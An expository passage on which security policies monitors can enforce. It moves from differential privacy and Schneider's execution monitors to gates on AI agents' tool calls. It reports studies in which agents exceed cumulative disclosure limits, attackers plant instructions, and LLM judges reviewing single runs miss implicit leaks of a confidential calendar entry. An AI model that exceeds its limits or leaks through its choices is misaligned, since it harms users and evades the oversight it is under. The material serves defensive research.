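Both theorems hold even if the analyst chooses each query after seeing the previous answers, and even across databases whose owners don't know of each other. Two hospitals' k-anonymous files can together reveal a patient's diagnosis, but if each hospital instead publishes statistics with ε = 0.5, the combined ε for a patient of both is at most 1. Dwork and Roth consider a man who appears in 10,000 databases during his life. To keep his total privacy loss at about 1, each database can use an ε of roughly 1/800.

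### The privacy budget

An owner can set a limit on the total, called a privacy budget, and have the system deduct the ε of every answer. With a budget of 1 and an ε of 0.1 per count, the system answers ten counts and refuses the eleventh. Like the running total that stops split payments, this check stores only one number and makes one comparison per query, whereas auditing yes-or-no data can require a search.

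The refusals also reveal nothing if each query uses a fixed amount of the budget, because the analyst can add up the total himself. The earlier limit on how many staff directory entries a user may collect relied on a running count too, but nobody could say what 300 entries would reveal. Here, the limit has a proven guarantee that covers every combination of answers within the budget. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker's computing power or prior knowledge, and he can't weaken it by doing further calculations on the answers.

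The system wastes the budget if it subtracts more for a query than it needs to. Suppose an analyst wants to know how many people fall into each of 11 income bands. If the analyst asked for the 11 counts separately at 0.1 each, the system would subtract 1.1 from the budget. But adding or removing one person changes only one of the counts, so the system can release the whole table and subtract only 0.1. Dwork and Roth show that a system can sometimes answer an enormous number of queries with fairly little noise when the owner knows them all in advance or the system coordinates the noise across answers.

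### What the budget costs

The noise can make answers from small datasets useless. For a salary total, it must be large enough to hide the highest salary the system allows. With salaries in thousands of dollars, a cap of 100 and an ε of 0.1 give a typical error of about 1,400, while the true total for the ten staff in the table is 677. For 100,000 staff with a similar average salary, the total would be about 6.8 million, and the same error would be only 0.02% of it. Differential privacy works best for large populations and is of little use to an analyst studying one department or a rare disease.

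The budget also runs out. An analyst who doesn't know how many answers he will need can spend half of the remaining budget on each query and never use it up, but the noise then doubles with every query. An owner who refills the budget every month is in effect choosing a larger one, because privacy losses on the same records keep adding up. Dwork and Roth note that the reconstruction attacks impose a similar limit on every method.

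The mathematics doesn't determine which ε the owner should choose, either. Dwork calls the choice a social question and mentions values such as 0.01, 0.1 and, in some cases, ln 3 (about 1.1). One way to interpret ε is to imagine an attacker who initially sees a 50% chance that a certain person is in the database. The table shows how certain the answers could make him that she is in it, ignoring the one-in-a-million allowance in the third row.

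| Total ε | Largest change in probability | Greatest certainty from a 50% start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1.1 | 3 times | 75% |
| 6.3 | about 550 times | 99.8% |
| 10 | about 22,000 times | 99.995% |

These are upper limits, and an actual attacker may learn far less. But 100 queries at 0.1 each are enough to raise the limit to 99.8% certainty, which is a weak guarantee on its own. Dividing the same budget of 1.1 equally among 100 counts would protect people much better but raise the typical error of each count from 14 to about 130.

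The guarantee may also be weaker than it appears. *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a doctoral thesis, finds that several query systems with differential privacy assume that each person has at most one record. If a hospital's database has a record for every visit, a patient with 50 visits has 50 records, and an ε of 0.1 per record amounts to 5 for her.

### Facts about groups

Differential privacy limits how much more an attacker can learn about a person because her record is in the database. It doesn't limit what he can infer about her from results the database would give without her record. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise a smoker's premiums whether or not the smoker took part. In Dwork's example, an attacker knows that Alan Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. If a database reveals that average, the attacker can work out Turing's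 height even though Turing isn't in the database.

The clerk in the army office can make the same kind of inference. Suppose the army has thousands of captains, all on the same pay, and publishes average pay by rank with differential privacy. The noise hardly changes the average, and the clerk can look up that Ames is a captain, so he still learns what Ames earns. He would learn it even if the army left Ames out of the calculation, so differential privacy's guarantee holds, but the release violates a policy that keeps individual salaries secret.

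Protection also weakens for groups. A mechanism that guarantees ε for one person guarantees only *k*ε for *k* people together, so a family of five has 0.5 when each member has 0.1. This is necessary, because a statistic that barely changed when thousands of records changed would be useless. Differential privacy therefore can't hide the secrets that owners of sensitive collections often care about, such as an agency's total staff or an army's capacity to fight. A noisy count of the agency's staff hides whether any one person works there but reveals the total to within a few dozen.

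## What a check that remembers past actions can enforce

A system with a privacy budget can answer a query ten times and refuse it the eleventh time, because its check uses a running total. A memoryless check can't do this, because it always gives the same answer to the same request. Its behaviour is determined by the set *A* of actions it allows, and it allows an execution if every action in the execution belongs to *A*. If *A* contains *a* and *b*, the check allows any sequence made from the two, including *a* then *b*, *b* then *a*, and *a* fifty times in a row.

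A memoryless check can therefore exactly enforce a policy only if the policy has the form "every action is in *A*". Such a policy is easy to enforce because the check only has to look up each request. To prove that a memoryless check cannot enforce some other policy, it is enough to find acceptable executions whose actions someone could reorder or repeat to make a forbidden execution.

The policy that a program may not send messages after it reads a file fails this test. With two kinds of action, there are four possible memoryless checks.

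| Actions the check allows | Send, then read (acceptable) | Read, then send (forbidden) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | blocked | blocked |
| reading only | blocked | blocked |
| sending only | blocked | blocked |
| both | allowed | allowed |

No row allows the acceptable run and blocks the forbidden one. The owner can have a program that never reads or a program that never sends, and which restriction does less harm depends on the program's job. A more sophisticated test, such as a language model in place of the lookup, still only changes which actions are in *A* if its only input is the current request. If its answers vary at random, repeating a request makes it more likely to be allowed at least once.

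### Monitors that can stop a program

Schneider analysed a much stronger kind of mechanism, which checks each step of a running program before it happens and stops the program if the step would break the policy. He calls this execution monitoring and counts reference monitors and firewalls as examples. The term excludes tools that analyse a program's code to work out everything it might do, because an execution monitor uses only the steps taken so far.

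He derives three conditions that a policy must meet before such a monitor can enforce it:

- The policy must judge each execution on its own. A monitor follows one execution, so it can't enforce a rule such as noninterference, whose violations appear only when someone compares several.
- Once a partial execution is unacceptable, no later step may make it acceptable again. The program could stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let a violation through in the hope that a later step will repair it.
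- Every unacceptable execution must become unacceptable after a finite number of steps. Otherwise there is no moment at which the monitor should act.

A policy that meets all three is a safety property, and Schneider proved that execution monitors can enforce only safety properties. A ban on opening certain files is a safety property, since the violation happens when the program opens one. A 10,000-dollar limit on the total unapproved payments for one purchase is also a safety property, because the violation happens at the payment that takes the total over the limit. A rule that nobody waits forever for a printer is not a safety property, because however long a user has waited, the printer may still become free.

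Schneider's security automaton for the rule about reading and sending has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and starts in the first. Reading a file moves it to the second state, and any other step leaves it in the first. The second state has a transition for every step except sending a message, so if the program tries to send one, the monitor stops the program. The monitor needs one bit of memory to allow "send, then read" and block "read, then send", and no row of the table does both.

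The bit doesn't record which file the program read, so a program that opens a public timetable can no longer send messages either. The owner also has to define the two actions correctly. Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and the automaton enforces the intended rule only if its definition of sending covers them all.

Some safety properties need a record that grows without limit. Schneider's example is a rule that a variable must always equal the sum of all its earlier values. He expects practical policies to need little memory, and he shows that checking takes less work if steps that don't change the automaton's state, such as a second file read, never reach the monitor. He and Úlfar Erlingsson built prototypes that write the automaton into the program's machine code or Java code, so that the program halts itself when it is about to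 break the rule.

Two execution monitors following the same program enforce both of their policies, because the program stops as soon as either monitor rejects a step. But together they add no rule beyond those two policies. If one monitor limits card payments to 10,000 and the other limits bank transfers to 10,000, an employee can still spend 20,000 by using both.

### Steps a monitor can't prevent

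Not every safety property is enforceable. Suppose a policy forbids waiting more than 60 seconds for a resource. A violation happens at a definite moment, so the policy is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing. Schneider notes that a monitor could enforce the limit if it were measured in execution steps, because stopping the program stops the count.

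*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, separates actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. One of the paper's example policies forbids logging in for three time units after a failed attempt. A monitor can enforce this policy by refusing logins during that time. Another policy requires a delivery within three time units of each request. A monitor can't enforce this one, because if no delivery has been made after three units, it can't prevent the next tick, which breaks the rule.

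In general, a monitor can enforce a safety property only if every violation happens at an action it controls. For a spending limit, this means every payment has to pass through the monitor. If a customer can also pay by telephone, and the monitor records these payments only afterwards, a telephone payment can take the total over the limit. The monitor can then block further payments, but it can't bring the total back down.

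### Older rules with memory

Brewer and Nash (1989) proposed the Chinese Wall policy for analysts who advise competing companies. Under this policy, an analyst who has read General Motors files may no longer read Ford's. The system groups companies into conflict-of-interest classes, and the check has to remember which company each analyst opened first in each class. If a check without memory let an analyst open either of two competitors at the start, it would always let the analyst open both, so the firm would have to assign each analyst's companies in advance.

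If five oil companies form one class, the policy requires at least five analysts to cover them all. Brewer and Nash also found that a record of what each analyst has read isn't enough. Suppose one analyst works for Oil Company A and a bank, and a colleague works for Oil Company B and the same bank. The first analyst copies A's plans into one of the bank's files, and the colleague opens it. Both have obeyed the reading rule, but the colleague now knows the plans of two competitors.

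Brewer and Nash therefore restrict writing too. An analyst may write to a company's files only if he can't read any other company's files, except information that no longer identifies the company it describes. An analyst who has opened the files of two clients can't write to either. This closes the route through the bank, but it also blocks much legitimate work.

Separation of duty guards against fraud by dividing a transaction among several people. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) describes a purchase with four steps: authorising the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice and authorising payment. If a different person performs each step, nobody can pay for undelivered goods without at least one accomplice.

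A memoryless check can enforce a rule that one person requests a payment and another approves it by giving people fixed roles. In an office of five with two requesters and three approvers, this allows 2 × 3 = 6 possible pairs, and no other division gives more. If the system instead stores the requester's name with each payment and only forbids that person to approve it, all 5 × 4 = 20 pairs are possible. The first approach is called static separation of duty, and the second dynamic separation of duty. The static version forbids pairs that the rule allows, so a small office may be unable to approve payments when all its approvers are on holiday.

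In the 1990s, browsers began to run small programs that arrived with web pages. *History-based Access Control for Mobile Code* (Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary, 1998) describes a system for Java that keeps a selective history of each program's requests. Its policies can let an unknown program either work on local files, as an editor does, or connect to the network, as a browser does. Once the program has done one, it is not allowed to do the other. Refusing both to every unknown program would be safe but would prevent many useful programs from running.

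Stack inspection, Java's standard check at the time, looked at which code was in the middle of running. Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control Based on Execution History*, describe how this fails. A trusted program asks an untrusted plug-in for the name of a temporary file to delete, and the plug-in gives the name of an important file instead. By the time the trusted program deletes the file, the plug-in has finished running, so the check finds only trusted code and allows the deletion. Abadi and Fournet propose reducing a program's rights whenever less trusted code runs, and keeping them reduced afterwards unless trusted code explicitly restores them.

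### Predicting where permitted steps can lead

Saltzer and Schroeder's question about whether O'Hara could ever get access to file X concerns steps that change the permissions themselves. Schneider's security automaton for access control can handle these steps because its state is the whole table of rights, and it checks commands that grant or remove a right like any other step. A monitor can therefore enforce a rule that O'Hara must never hold the right to read X by refusing the command that would give it to him.

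An administrator may want to know in advance whether the permitted commands could ever lead to a forbidden outcome. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied this in *Protection in Operating Systems*. In their model, a command checks whether certain rights are in a table of users' rights to files and, if they are, adds or deletes rights or creates or removes users and files. For example, a command may let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. They proved that no program can determine, for every set of commands and every starting table, whether some sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that lacked it.

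The proof shows that such commands can imitate any computer. A chain of users in the table represents the computer's memory, the rights in their cells represent the stored symbols, and each command carries out one step of the computation. The commands add the right in question only when the computation ends. So a program that could always predict whether the right will appear could also predict whether any computation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

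The question can be answered for some restricted systems. If the commands can't create users or files, the number of possible tables is finite and a program can search them all, although the search could take a very long time. Five users, ten files and two rights allow 2¹⁰⁰ tables, or about 10³⁰. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also gave a method for systems in which each command makes only one change.

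The undecidability result limits prediction, but the monitor can still refuse the last command. By then, O'Hara's colleagues may have arranged a project around sharing X with him through a series of permitted steps.

### Withholding and inserting actions

Stopping a program can cause damage. Suppose a program moves money by taking it from one account and then adding it to another, and the policy requires a matching deposit for every withdrawal. Right after the withdrawal, the run violates the policy, but the deposit will fix that, so the policy isn't a safety property. A monitor that can only stop the program must either refuse every withdrawal or risk a run that ends before the deposit.

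Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, study a stronger monitor, the edit automaton, which can also withhold and insert actions. For the money transfer, it holds back the withdrawal and lets the program continue as if the withdrawal had happened. The monitor carries out both the withdrawal and the deposit once the program requests the deposit, so no money moves if that request never comes.

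With this method, edit automata can enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An endless run satisfies such a property exactly when the run so far is acceptable at infinitely many moments. At each of these moments, the monitor can safely release everything it has withheld. Every safety property is a renewal property. To enforce a renewal property, the monitor must be able to compute whether a partial run is acceptable, and a run with no actions must be acceptable.

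Edit automata still cannot enforce some reasonable policies. Suppose a program must eventually close every file it opens, and it opens file 2 before closing file 1, file 3 before closing file 2, and so on forever. It closes each file eventually, but once it has opened the first, at least one file is always open. An edit automaton would therefore withhold the program's actions forever.

Withholding also helps with combined effects. A running total catches an employee who splits an 18,000-dollar purchase, but only after the first 9,000 dollars has gone out. A monitor that holds all payment orders until evening can add up those for the same supplier and send them to a manager before any money moves, though every supplier then has to wait until evening.

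The method assumes that the program can carry on without the real result of the withheld action. Ligatti and colleagues show that this fails for email, because a monitor can't pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, check what the program does with it and then decide not to send the message. Some actions also have a different effect if the monitor releases them later. A monitor also can't insert an action that needs a secret key it doesn't have.

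Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, sort actions by what the monitor can do about them.

| Monitor can prevent it | Monitor can insert it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | opening a file |
| yes | no | sending an email |
| no | yes | a delay before handling a request |
| no | no | a tick of the clock |

Ligatti and colleagues proved their result for systems in which every action belongs in the top row. As more actions belong in the other rows, the monitor becomes more like one that can only stop the program.

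### Tool calls that can't be undone

Many of an AI agent's tool calls take effect outside the system immediately. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which policies a monitor can enforce in that situation. The monitor, which Ray calls a gate, receives each proposed call and the history of calls that took effect. It may allow the call, block it or replace it with another, but it can't undo a call that has taken effect. Ray requires the gate to prevent every violation and leave every acceptable run unchanged.

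Under these requirements, a gate can enforce only safety properties. If a policy isn't a safety property, it forbids some endless run whose every finite beginning is also the beginning of an acceptable run. When an agent proposes that forbidden run one call at a time, the gate can't block any call, because the agent might be carrying out an acceptable run, which the gate must leave alone. The gate therefore allows the whole forbidden run. Ray shows that replacing calls or deciding at random doesn't remove this limit. Conversely, a gate can enforce any safety property that permits at least one run, as long as it has enough memory to recognise whether a partial run is still acceptable.

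Ray's example of a policy that irreversibility makes impossible to enforce exactly is that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton would hold the payment until the confirmation came. A gate must decide when the agent proposes the payment. If it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm, and if it blocks the payment, it also blocks runs in which the agent would have confirmed. An owner can instead require the confirmation before the payment, which is a safety property, but this stricter rule blocks any agent that pays first and confirms afterwards.

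Limits on totals survive, because they are safety properties. One of Ray's policies caps the transfers to each recipient on each day. The gate keeps a counter for every pair of recipient and day, and allows a transfer of *v* only if

(amount already sent) + *v* ≤ cap

With a cap of 10,000, the gate allows 9,000 to one supplier and then blocks another 9,000 to the same supplier, but still allows 9,000 to a different one. Each new day starts a new counter, so the gate never has to reset one. The day has to come from a clock the agent can't influence, or the agent could get a fresh allowance by giving tomorrow's date.

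The counter works because a program can add up amounts without error. Another of Ray's policies forbids emailing personal information to anyone outside an approved list, and enforcing it depends on a fallible judgement of what each email contains. Ray tested gates that use language models as judges on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which attackers try to mislead an agent. One gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it blocked 78% of the calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%. Another gate blocked only 12% of calls but left 30 successful attacks, a reduction that could be due to chance.

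### Analysing and changing rules that count

Someone who writes such rules may want software to check them for mistakes, for instance by working out whether they could ever refuse anything. Ray proves that no program can decide this for every rule set if the rules may use two counters that can be raised, lowered and tested for zero, because such counters, like Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's commands, can imitate any computer. The gate can still apply the rules to each call.

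Ray also describes a class of rules for which a program can always answer the question. Counters in this class only go up, and the rules compare them with fixed numbers, never with each other. All totals above the cap have the same consequences, so the program needs to consider only finitely many values. Each recipient's counter is also independent of the others, so if the rules can refuse a transfer to anyone, the program will find a case with a single recipient. The problem is in PSPACE, meaning that the memory needed grows at most polynomially with the size of the rules, though the search may take very long. The class covers daily caps, rate limits and a ban on sending after the user withdraws permission. It excludes budgets that refunds can replenish, because their counters would go down.

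When permissions can be used only a limited number of times, widening one can block a legitimate sequence of actions and allow an unwanted one. In an example from *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), an agent has two single-use permissions, the first to delete file B and the second to delete file A. The monitor uses the first permission that covers each request, so the agent can delete A and then B. If the owner widens the first permission to cover either file, the monitor uses it up on A, and the same task fails because the remaining permission doesn't cover B. The agent can also now delete A twice if someone recreates it in between.

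Agenra tries to prove that every sequence of calls the old rules allowed will still work under the new ones. In a test on 51 rule changes that its developers wrote, it approved all 21 that kept every sequence working and none of the 30 that broke at least one. Approval doesn't establish that a change is safe. For example, raising an agent's limit from one email to two keeps every old sequence working but also lets the agent send a second email.

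A monitor with a counter also needs a rule for when to update it. Agenra counts a call before the tool runs, even if the call then fails, so an agent allowed only one email can't try again if that email fails. If the monitor counted calls only after they succeeded, the agent could start a second payment while the first was still pending. Shivakumar and colleagues assume in their proofs that the monitor handles one call at a time. Otherwise, the monitor could check two simultaneous payments of 9,000 against a total of zero and allow both.

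### A test with live agents

In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested how often an agent exceeds a cumulative limit when nothing tracks the total. They gave the language model Qwen3-30B tools for working with a calendar whose owner had agreed to a limited total amount of disclosure. Each disclosure was permissible on its own. They ran the task 60 times without a guard, 60 times with a guard that compared each action with the task's purpose, and 60 times with a guard that added up the disclosures and refused any that would exceed the limit. They repeated the experiment with a second model, Gemma-4.

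| Guard | Qwen3-30B runs over the limit | Gemma-4 runs over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 22 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| checks each action's purpose | 20 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| adds up disclosures | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The difference between 22 and 20 is well within chance, which fits the argument about memoryless checks, since every disclosure served the task's purpose and only the total was wrong. The counting guard's zero is what its design should produce, and Pandey and colleagues present it as confirmation that the guard works as intended. The guard also refused nothing in 120 control runs that stayed within the limit, but with 60 runs for each of the two control tasks, its false refusal rate on either could still be as high as about 5%.

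The results for Gemma-4 show that a system without a counting guard may never exceed the limit, but its owner is then relying on how the model happens to behave. Replacing Gemma-4 with Qwen3-30B would have put 37% of the runs over the limit. The test used a single artificial task, so this rate is weak evidence of how often agents exceed such limits in ordinary work.

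## Policies that only a comparison of executions can test

A clinic phones a patient after a blood test, and her flatmate hears who is calling. If the clinic phones only people who tested positive, he learns her result, but if it phones everyone whose results have arrived, he doesn't. The call may be word for word the same in both cases, so a recording of it can't show whether it gave away her result. That depends on whether the clinic would have phoned her after a negative test.

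A guard that adds up disclosures can't detect this leak, because there is only one disclosure and the clinic was allowed to make it. More generally, as Schneider explains, whether information flows from *x* to *y* in one execution depends partly on the values that *y* takes in other possible executions, which an execution monitor can't observe.

### Rules on sets of executions

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, define such policies mathematically. Let *T* be the set of all executions a system can produce. An ordinary rule, such as the ban on sending messages after reading a file, is a set *P* of acceptable executions. The system satisfies it if *T* ⊆ *P*, meaning all its executions are in *P*. A hyperproperty *H* is a set of acceptable systems, each written as a set of executions, and the system satisfies it if *T* ∈ *H*. A hyperproperty can therefore allow an execution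 in one system and forbid it in another, as with the clinic's call.

Hyperproperties can concern performance as well as secrecy. Suppose a service contract requires the mean response time over all executions to be below one second. An execution with a ten-second delay is acceptable if enough others are fast, so it can't be judged alone. All the information flow policies that Clarkson and Schneider investigated are also hyperproperties that no rule on single executions can express.

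Removing executions from a system can't make it violate a rule that applies to each execution separately, which is why a monitor can safely stop a run to enforce such a rule. But removing executions can cause a system to leak a secret. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that nondeterministically outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs doesn't depend on it. If a monitor stopped every run in which the output differed from the secret, every remaining run would output the secret.

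Some hyperproperties resemble safety properties, except that proving a violation can take several partial executions. If *k* partial executions are always enough, the hyperproperty is called *k*-safety. An ordinary safety property is 1-safety, because one partial execution is enough.

Suppose a system splits a secret into three shares, all needed to rebuild it, and outputs one share per run. The rule that it must never output all three across its runs is a 3-safety property, because it takes three runs, each harmless alone, to show a violation. A monitor can enforce this rule if it keeps its record from one run to the next. The runs then form one long execution, and the monitor blocks the last share.

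Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982, is the rule that high inputs must make no difference to what low users observe. A common form compares two runs, *t* and *t*′:

low inputs(*t*) = low inputs(*t*′) ⇒ low outputs(*t*) = low outputs(*t*′)

Any two runs the system can produce with the same low inputs must have the same low outputs. This is a 2-safety rule, because one pair of runs that breaks it proves a violation. At the clinic, such a pair would be a run in which the patient tests positive and a call follows, and an otherwise identical run in which the test is negative and there is no call. The patient took only one test, so only one of these runs happened, and a longer record wouldn't give the monitor the other one to compare.

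### Pairing a program with its copy

An owner who has the program's code can construct the missing run using a technique called self-composition. A verification tool combines the program with a copy of itself, gives both copies the same low inputs and lets their high inputs differ. Requiring the copies to produce equal low outputs is then an ordinary safety property of the combined program. Clarkson and Schneider prove that combining *k* copies likewise reduces any *k*-safety rule to an ordinary safety property. Standard methods for proving safety properties can therefore show that the clinic's software is noninterferent before the clinic installs it.

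This requires an accurate description of everything the program might do, which nobody has for an agent built on a language model. *PACE* (2026), a paper on controlling agents' tool calls, points out that a tool's code may not show how the agent chooses the tool's inputs. The paper uses probabilistic noninterference as a yardstick but doesn't claim to achieve it. This version of the rule compares how likely each output is.

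### The scheduling assistant

Pandey and colleagues describe an assistant whose user asks it to find a time for a team meeting next week. She allows it to share which slots in her calendar are free, but not why the others are busy. The table shows two possible runs.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Request | find a meeting time | find a meeting time |
| Free slots | 10 and 11 | 10 and 11 |
| Reason another slot is busy | ordinary meeting | confidential interview |
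| Slot offered | 10 | 11 |

In each run, the assistant reads the calendar, works out the free slots and proposes one, all of which it is permitted to do. Its message gives no reason for the choice. But a colleague who knows the assistant's habit of offering 11 when the calendar contains a confidential interview can infer the interview from that offer. An attacker may have planted an instruction that causes the habit, or it may be an accident of how the model chooses between equally good slots.

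Strict noninterference would forbid every offer, because the free times come from a private calendar. The policy therefore needs declassification, a deliberate, authorised release of some high information. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a paper on testing agents' security, similarly defines noninterference with permitted leakage. Pandey and colleagues write their condition with two functions. *D* extracts the part of the private data that the purpose authorises the assistant to use, here the free or busy status of each slot. α extracts the part of the output that matters to the policy, here the slots offered, any reason or label attached, the level of detail and the recipient. For every two runs *t* and *t*′,

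low(*t*) = low(*t*′) and *D*(high(*t*)) = *D*(high(*t*′)) ⇒ α(output(*t*)) = α(output(*t*′))

If two runs start from the same request and the same free slots, the assistant must make the same offer in both. Runs A and B start from the same request and free slots but have different offers, so an assistant that can produce both violates the policy.

### Why a monitor of single runs finds nothing

The condition holds for run B alone, because the only available pair is run B with itself, and the offer is the same in both. Run B could come from an assistant that offers slot 11 whatever the reason. Such an assistant reveals nothing about the interview, so a monitor that flags run B would raise a false alarm against it.

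The same argument applies to every run, so a monitor that observes one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must accept all of them and detect no violations. Pandey and colleagues' proof makes no assumption about how the monitor decides, so replacing a simple rule with a more capable language model doesn't change the result.

Their theorem depends on a strict definition of a false alarm. Flagging a run counts as a false alarm if any compliant assistant could have produced that run. An inspector who already knows that this particular assistant offers 10 whenever the busy slot is an ordinary meeting can correctly flag run B, but only by comparing it with what he knows of the assistant's other runs. Schneider left open how much more a mechanism with such knowledge could enforce.

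Pandey and colleagues divide an agent's authorisation policy into five parts, and the theorem covers only one of them. They treat the other four, which include staying within the user's task, staying within the scope of her consent and limiting cumulative disclosures, as rules on single runs. A suitable monitor can therefore enforce the limit on cumulative disclosures.

### Nine language models as judges

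To test whether this limit shows up in practice, Pandey and colleagues gave the steps of the two runs to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked each model to allow or block them. They ran ten versions of the scenario, with different slots, reasons and wording, three times each. The table counts the tests in which a model blocked at least one step or, in the last row, flagged the pair.

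| What the model received | Result |
|---|---|
| the leaking runs, one step at a time | eight models 0 of 30, Kimi-K2.6 3 of 30 |
| harmless runs with the same offer in both, one step at a time | seven models 0 of 30, Kimi-K2.6 1 of 30, DeepSeek V4 Pro 2 of 30 |
| a step that forwards data to an outsider on an injected instruction | all nine models 30 of 30 |
| both leaking runs together | eight models 30 of 30, Llama-4-Maverick 17 of 30 |

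The third row shows that the models did block a step that was visibly wrong. Kimi-K2.6 blocked about as many harmless runs as leaking ones, so its three blocks probably reflect general caution. Pandey and colleagues also built the workflow in LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, and added checks on tool permissions, purpose, consent and data origin. These checks allowed all three steps in both runs.

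The last row shows that the models had been missing the other run, since they found the leak once they had it. Llama-4-Maverick's result shows that access to both runs doesn't guarantee detection. The models also received two runs that already matched except for the hidden reason, and finding such a pair is a large part of the work in practice. The counts for pairs cover only leaking runs, so they don't show how often a model would flag a harmless pair. The three repetitions mainly measured whether a model's answers were stable, so each total of 30 represents only ten different scenarios.

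The scenarios were also synthetic, and the judges assessed prepared steps instead of acting as agents. The study is therefore good evidence that step-by-step review misses this kind of leak, but it doesn't show how often real assistants leak.

### Blocking more than the policy forbids

A monitor of single runs can stop the leak if we accept false alarms. It could refuse every proposal that the assistant sends after reading the reasons in the calendar. No reason would leak, but an assistant that reads the whole calendar at the start could never offer a time. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter policy that implies the absence of flow.

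Tracking data with labels blocks less, but it misses some leaks. *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (Devriese and Piessens, 2010) gives the example of a script on a webmail page that requests an image from an outside server. The script puts the text of the user's email into the image's web address, along with a 1 if the text contains "abc" and a 0 otherwise. Copying the text is an explicit flow, which a monitor can follow by carrying the text's label along. The 1 or 0 is an implicit flow, because the script chooses it based on the text instead of copying it from the email.

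The assistant's choice of slot 11 is also an implicit flow, since nobody copied the number from the interview's calendar entry. To catch it, the monitor has to treat as secret everything the assistant decides after reading the reasons. Pandey and colleagues conclude that such a monitor would reject nearly every later disclosure, whether or not it leaks.

Pandey and colleagues reviewed six guardrails for agents, including CaMeL and Fides, and found that none compares separate runs. The developers of Fides acknowledge that it doesn't prevent implicit flows through an agent's decisions. Pandey and colleagues based their review on the published designs and didn't run the software. They credited each design with the most information it could plausibly observe, so a real implementation may do worse on other kinds of violation. For violations that only a comparison of runs can reveal, the theorem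 means that software could do better only by comparing runs or by accepting false alarms.

The owner can also remove the assistant's freedom to choose. If it must always offer the earliest free slot, a monitor can look up the free slots and check each offer on its own. Pandey and colleagues prove that when the authorised data determine what an agent may disclose, the policy becomes a rule on single runs. The fixed rule is stricter than the original policy, because it forbids always offering the latest free slot, which would reveal no reasons either. The assistant can't follow any preference that the owner hasn't written into the rule, such as keeping the user's mornings quiet.

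### Comparing runs

A monitor can avoid false alarms of this kind by keeping earlier runs and comparing each new one with them. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) examines how much it has to store. If every run must produce the same output, the monitor needs to keep only the first run. If runs must agree on their outputs only when they agree on certain inputs, it has to keep the output for each value of those inputs it has seen.

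The assistant's policy is of the kind that is harder to check, because the monitor needs two runs with the same free slots before it can compare anything. A week of 40 one-hour slots has 2⁴⁰ possible patterns of free and busy, or about a trillion. Real calendars repeat more than random ones, but the monitor may still wait a long time for a match. Even then, the match comes too late for the earlier run, because the assistant has already sent that run's offer and a colleague who knows the habit has learned the reason.

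*Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) describes RVHyper, a tool that reduces the work of storing and comparing runs. When runs begin in the same way, the tool stores their shared beginning only once. If the order of the two runs doesn't matter, as in the scheduling policy, it checks each pair once instead of twice. It reports a violation as a set of runs, so a person can see which outputs differed.

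Even a monitor that stores every run it observes can't detect violations of some information flow policies. One such policy, generalised noninterference, allows low users to see outputs that vary for harmless reasons. For any two runs, it requires the system to be capable of a third that combines the high inputs of one with everything low users observe in the other. No finite number of observed runs can prove a violation, because the required third run may still occur. Finkbeiner and colleagues found that most rules of this form can't be monitored when the number of runs is unlimited.

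An auditor can create a matching pair of executions, rather than wait for one, by running the assistant twice on test calendars that differ only in the hidden reason and comparing the times it offers. Pandey and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, having fixed their analysis in advance. They also checked that the model was sharing times, since an assistant that refuses to share anything can't leak. They found no leak in 80 trials.

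With no leaks in 80 trials, the true leak rate in that test is at most 3.7%, with 95% confidence. An assistant that leaked in 1% of trials would have a 45% chance of showing no leaks in 80. The result also applies to only one model and one set of prompts. Pandey and colleagues point out that the safety here came from the model's behaviour, which may change with the next model, and that a monitor of single runs could not have detected a leak.

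### When the agent chooses at random

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an assistant may offer 10 in one run and 11 in the next by chance. This violates the two-run condition, even though the random difference reveals nothing about the interview. For random agents, Pandey and colleagues therefore require that the probability of each offer not depend on the hidden reason, given the request and the free slots.

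With this requirement, runs A and B no longer prove a leak, because a random choice unrelated to the hidden entry could have produced both. An auditor has to estimate how often the assistant makes each offer, which takes many runs. Suppose it offers 11 in half of the runs when the hidden entry is an ordinary meeting, and in 60% when it is an interview. The auditor needs nearly 400 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the difference is one percentage point, he needs about 39,000 of each.

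Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of runs is enough to detect leaks in every possible agent, because a leak can always be too small for the sample. An auditor can still choose what size of leak to look for and do enough runs for that size.

### Computing the offer without the secret

An owner can also compute each output only from data that its recipient is allowed to have, without judging the assistant's behaviour. Devriese and Piessens developed this idea, called secure multi-execution, for programs in web browsers. The system runs the program once for each secrecy level and controls what each copy can read and send.

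| | Low copy | High copy |
|---|---|---|
| Low inputs | real values | the same values, taken from the low copy |
| High inputs | dummy values | real values |
| Low outputs | sent | discarded |
| High outputs | discarded | sent |

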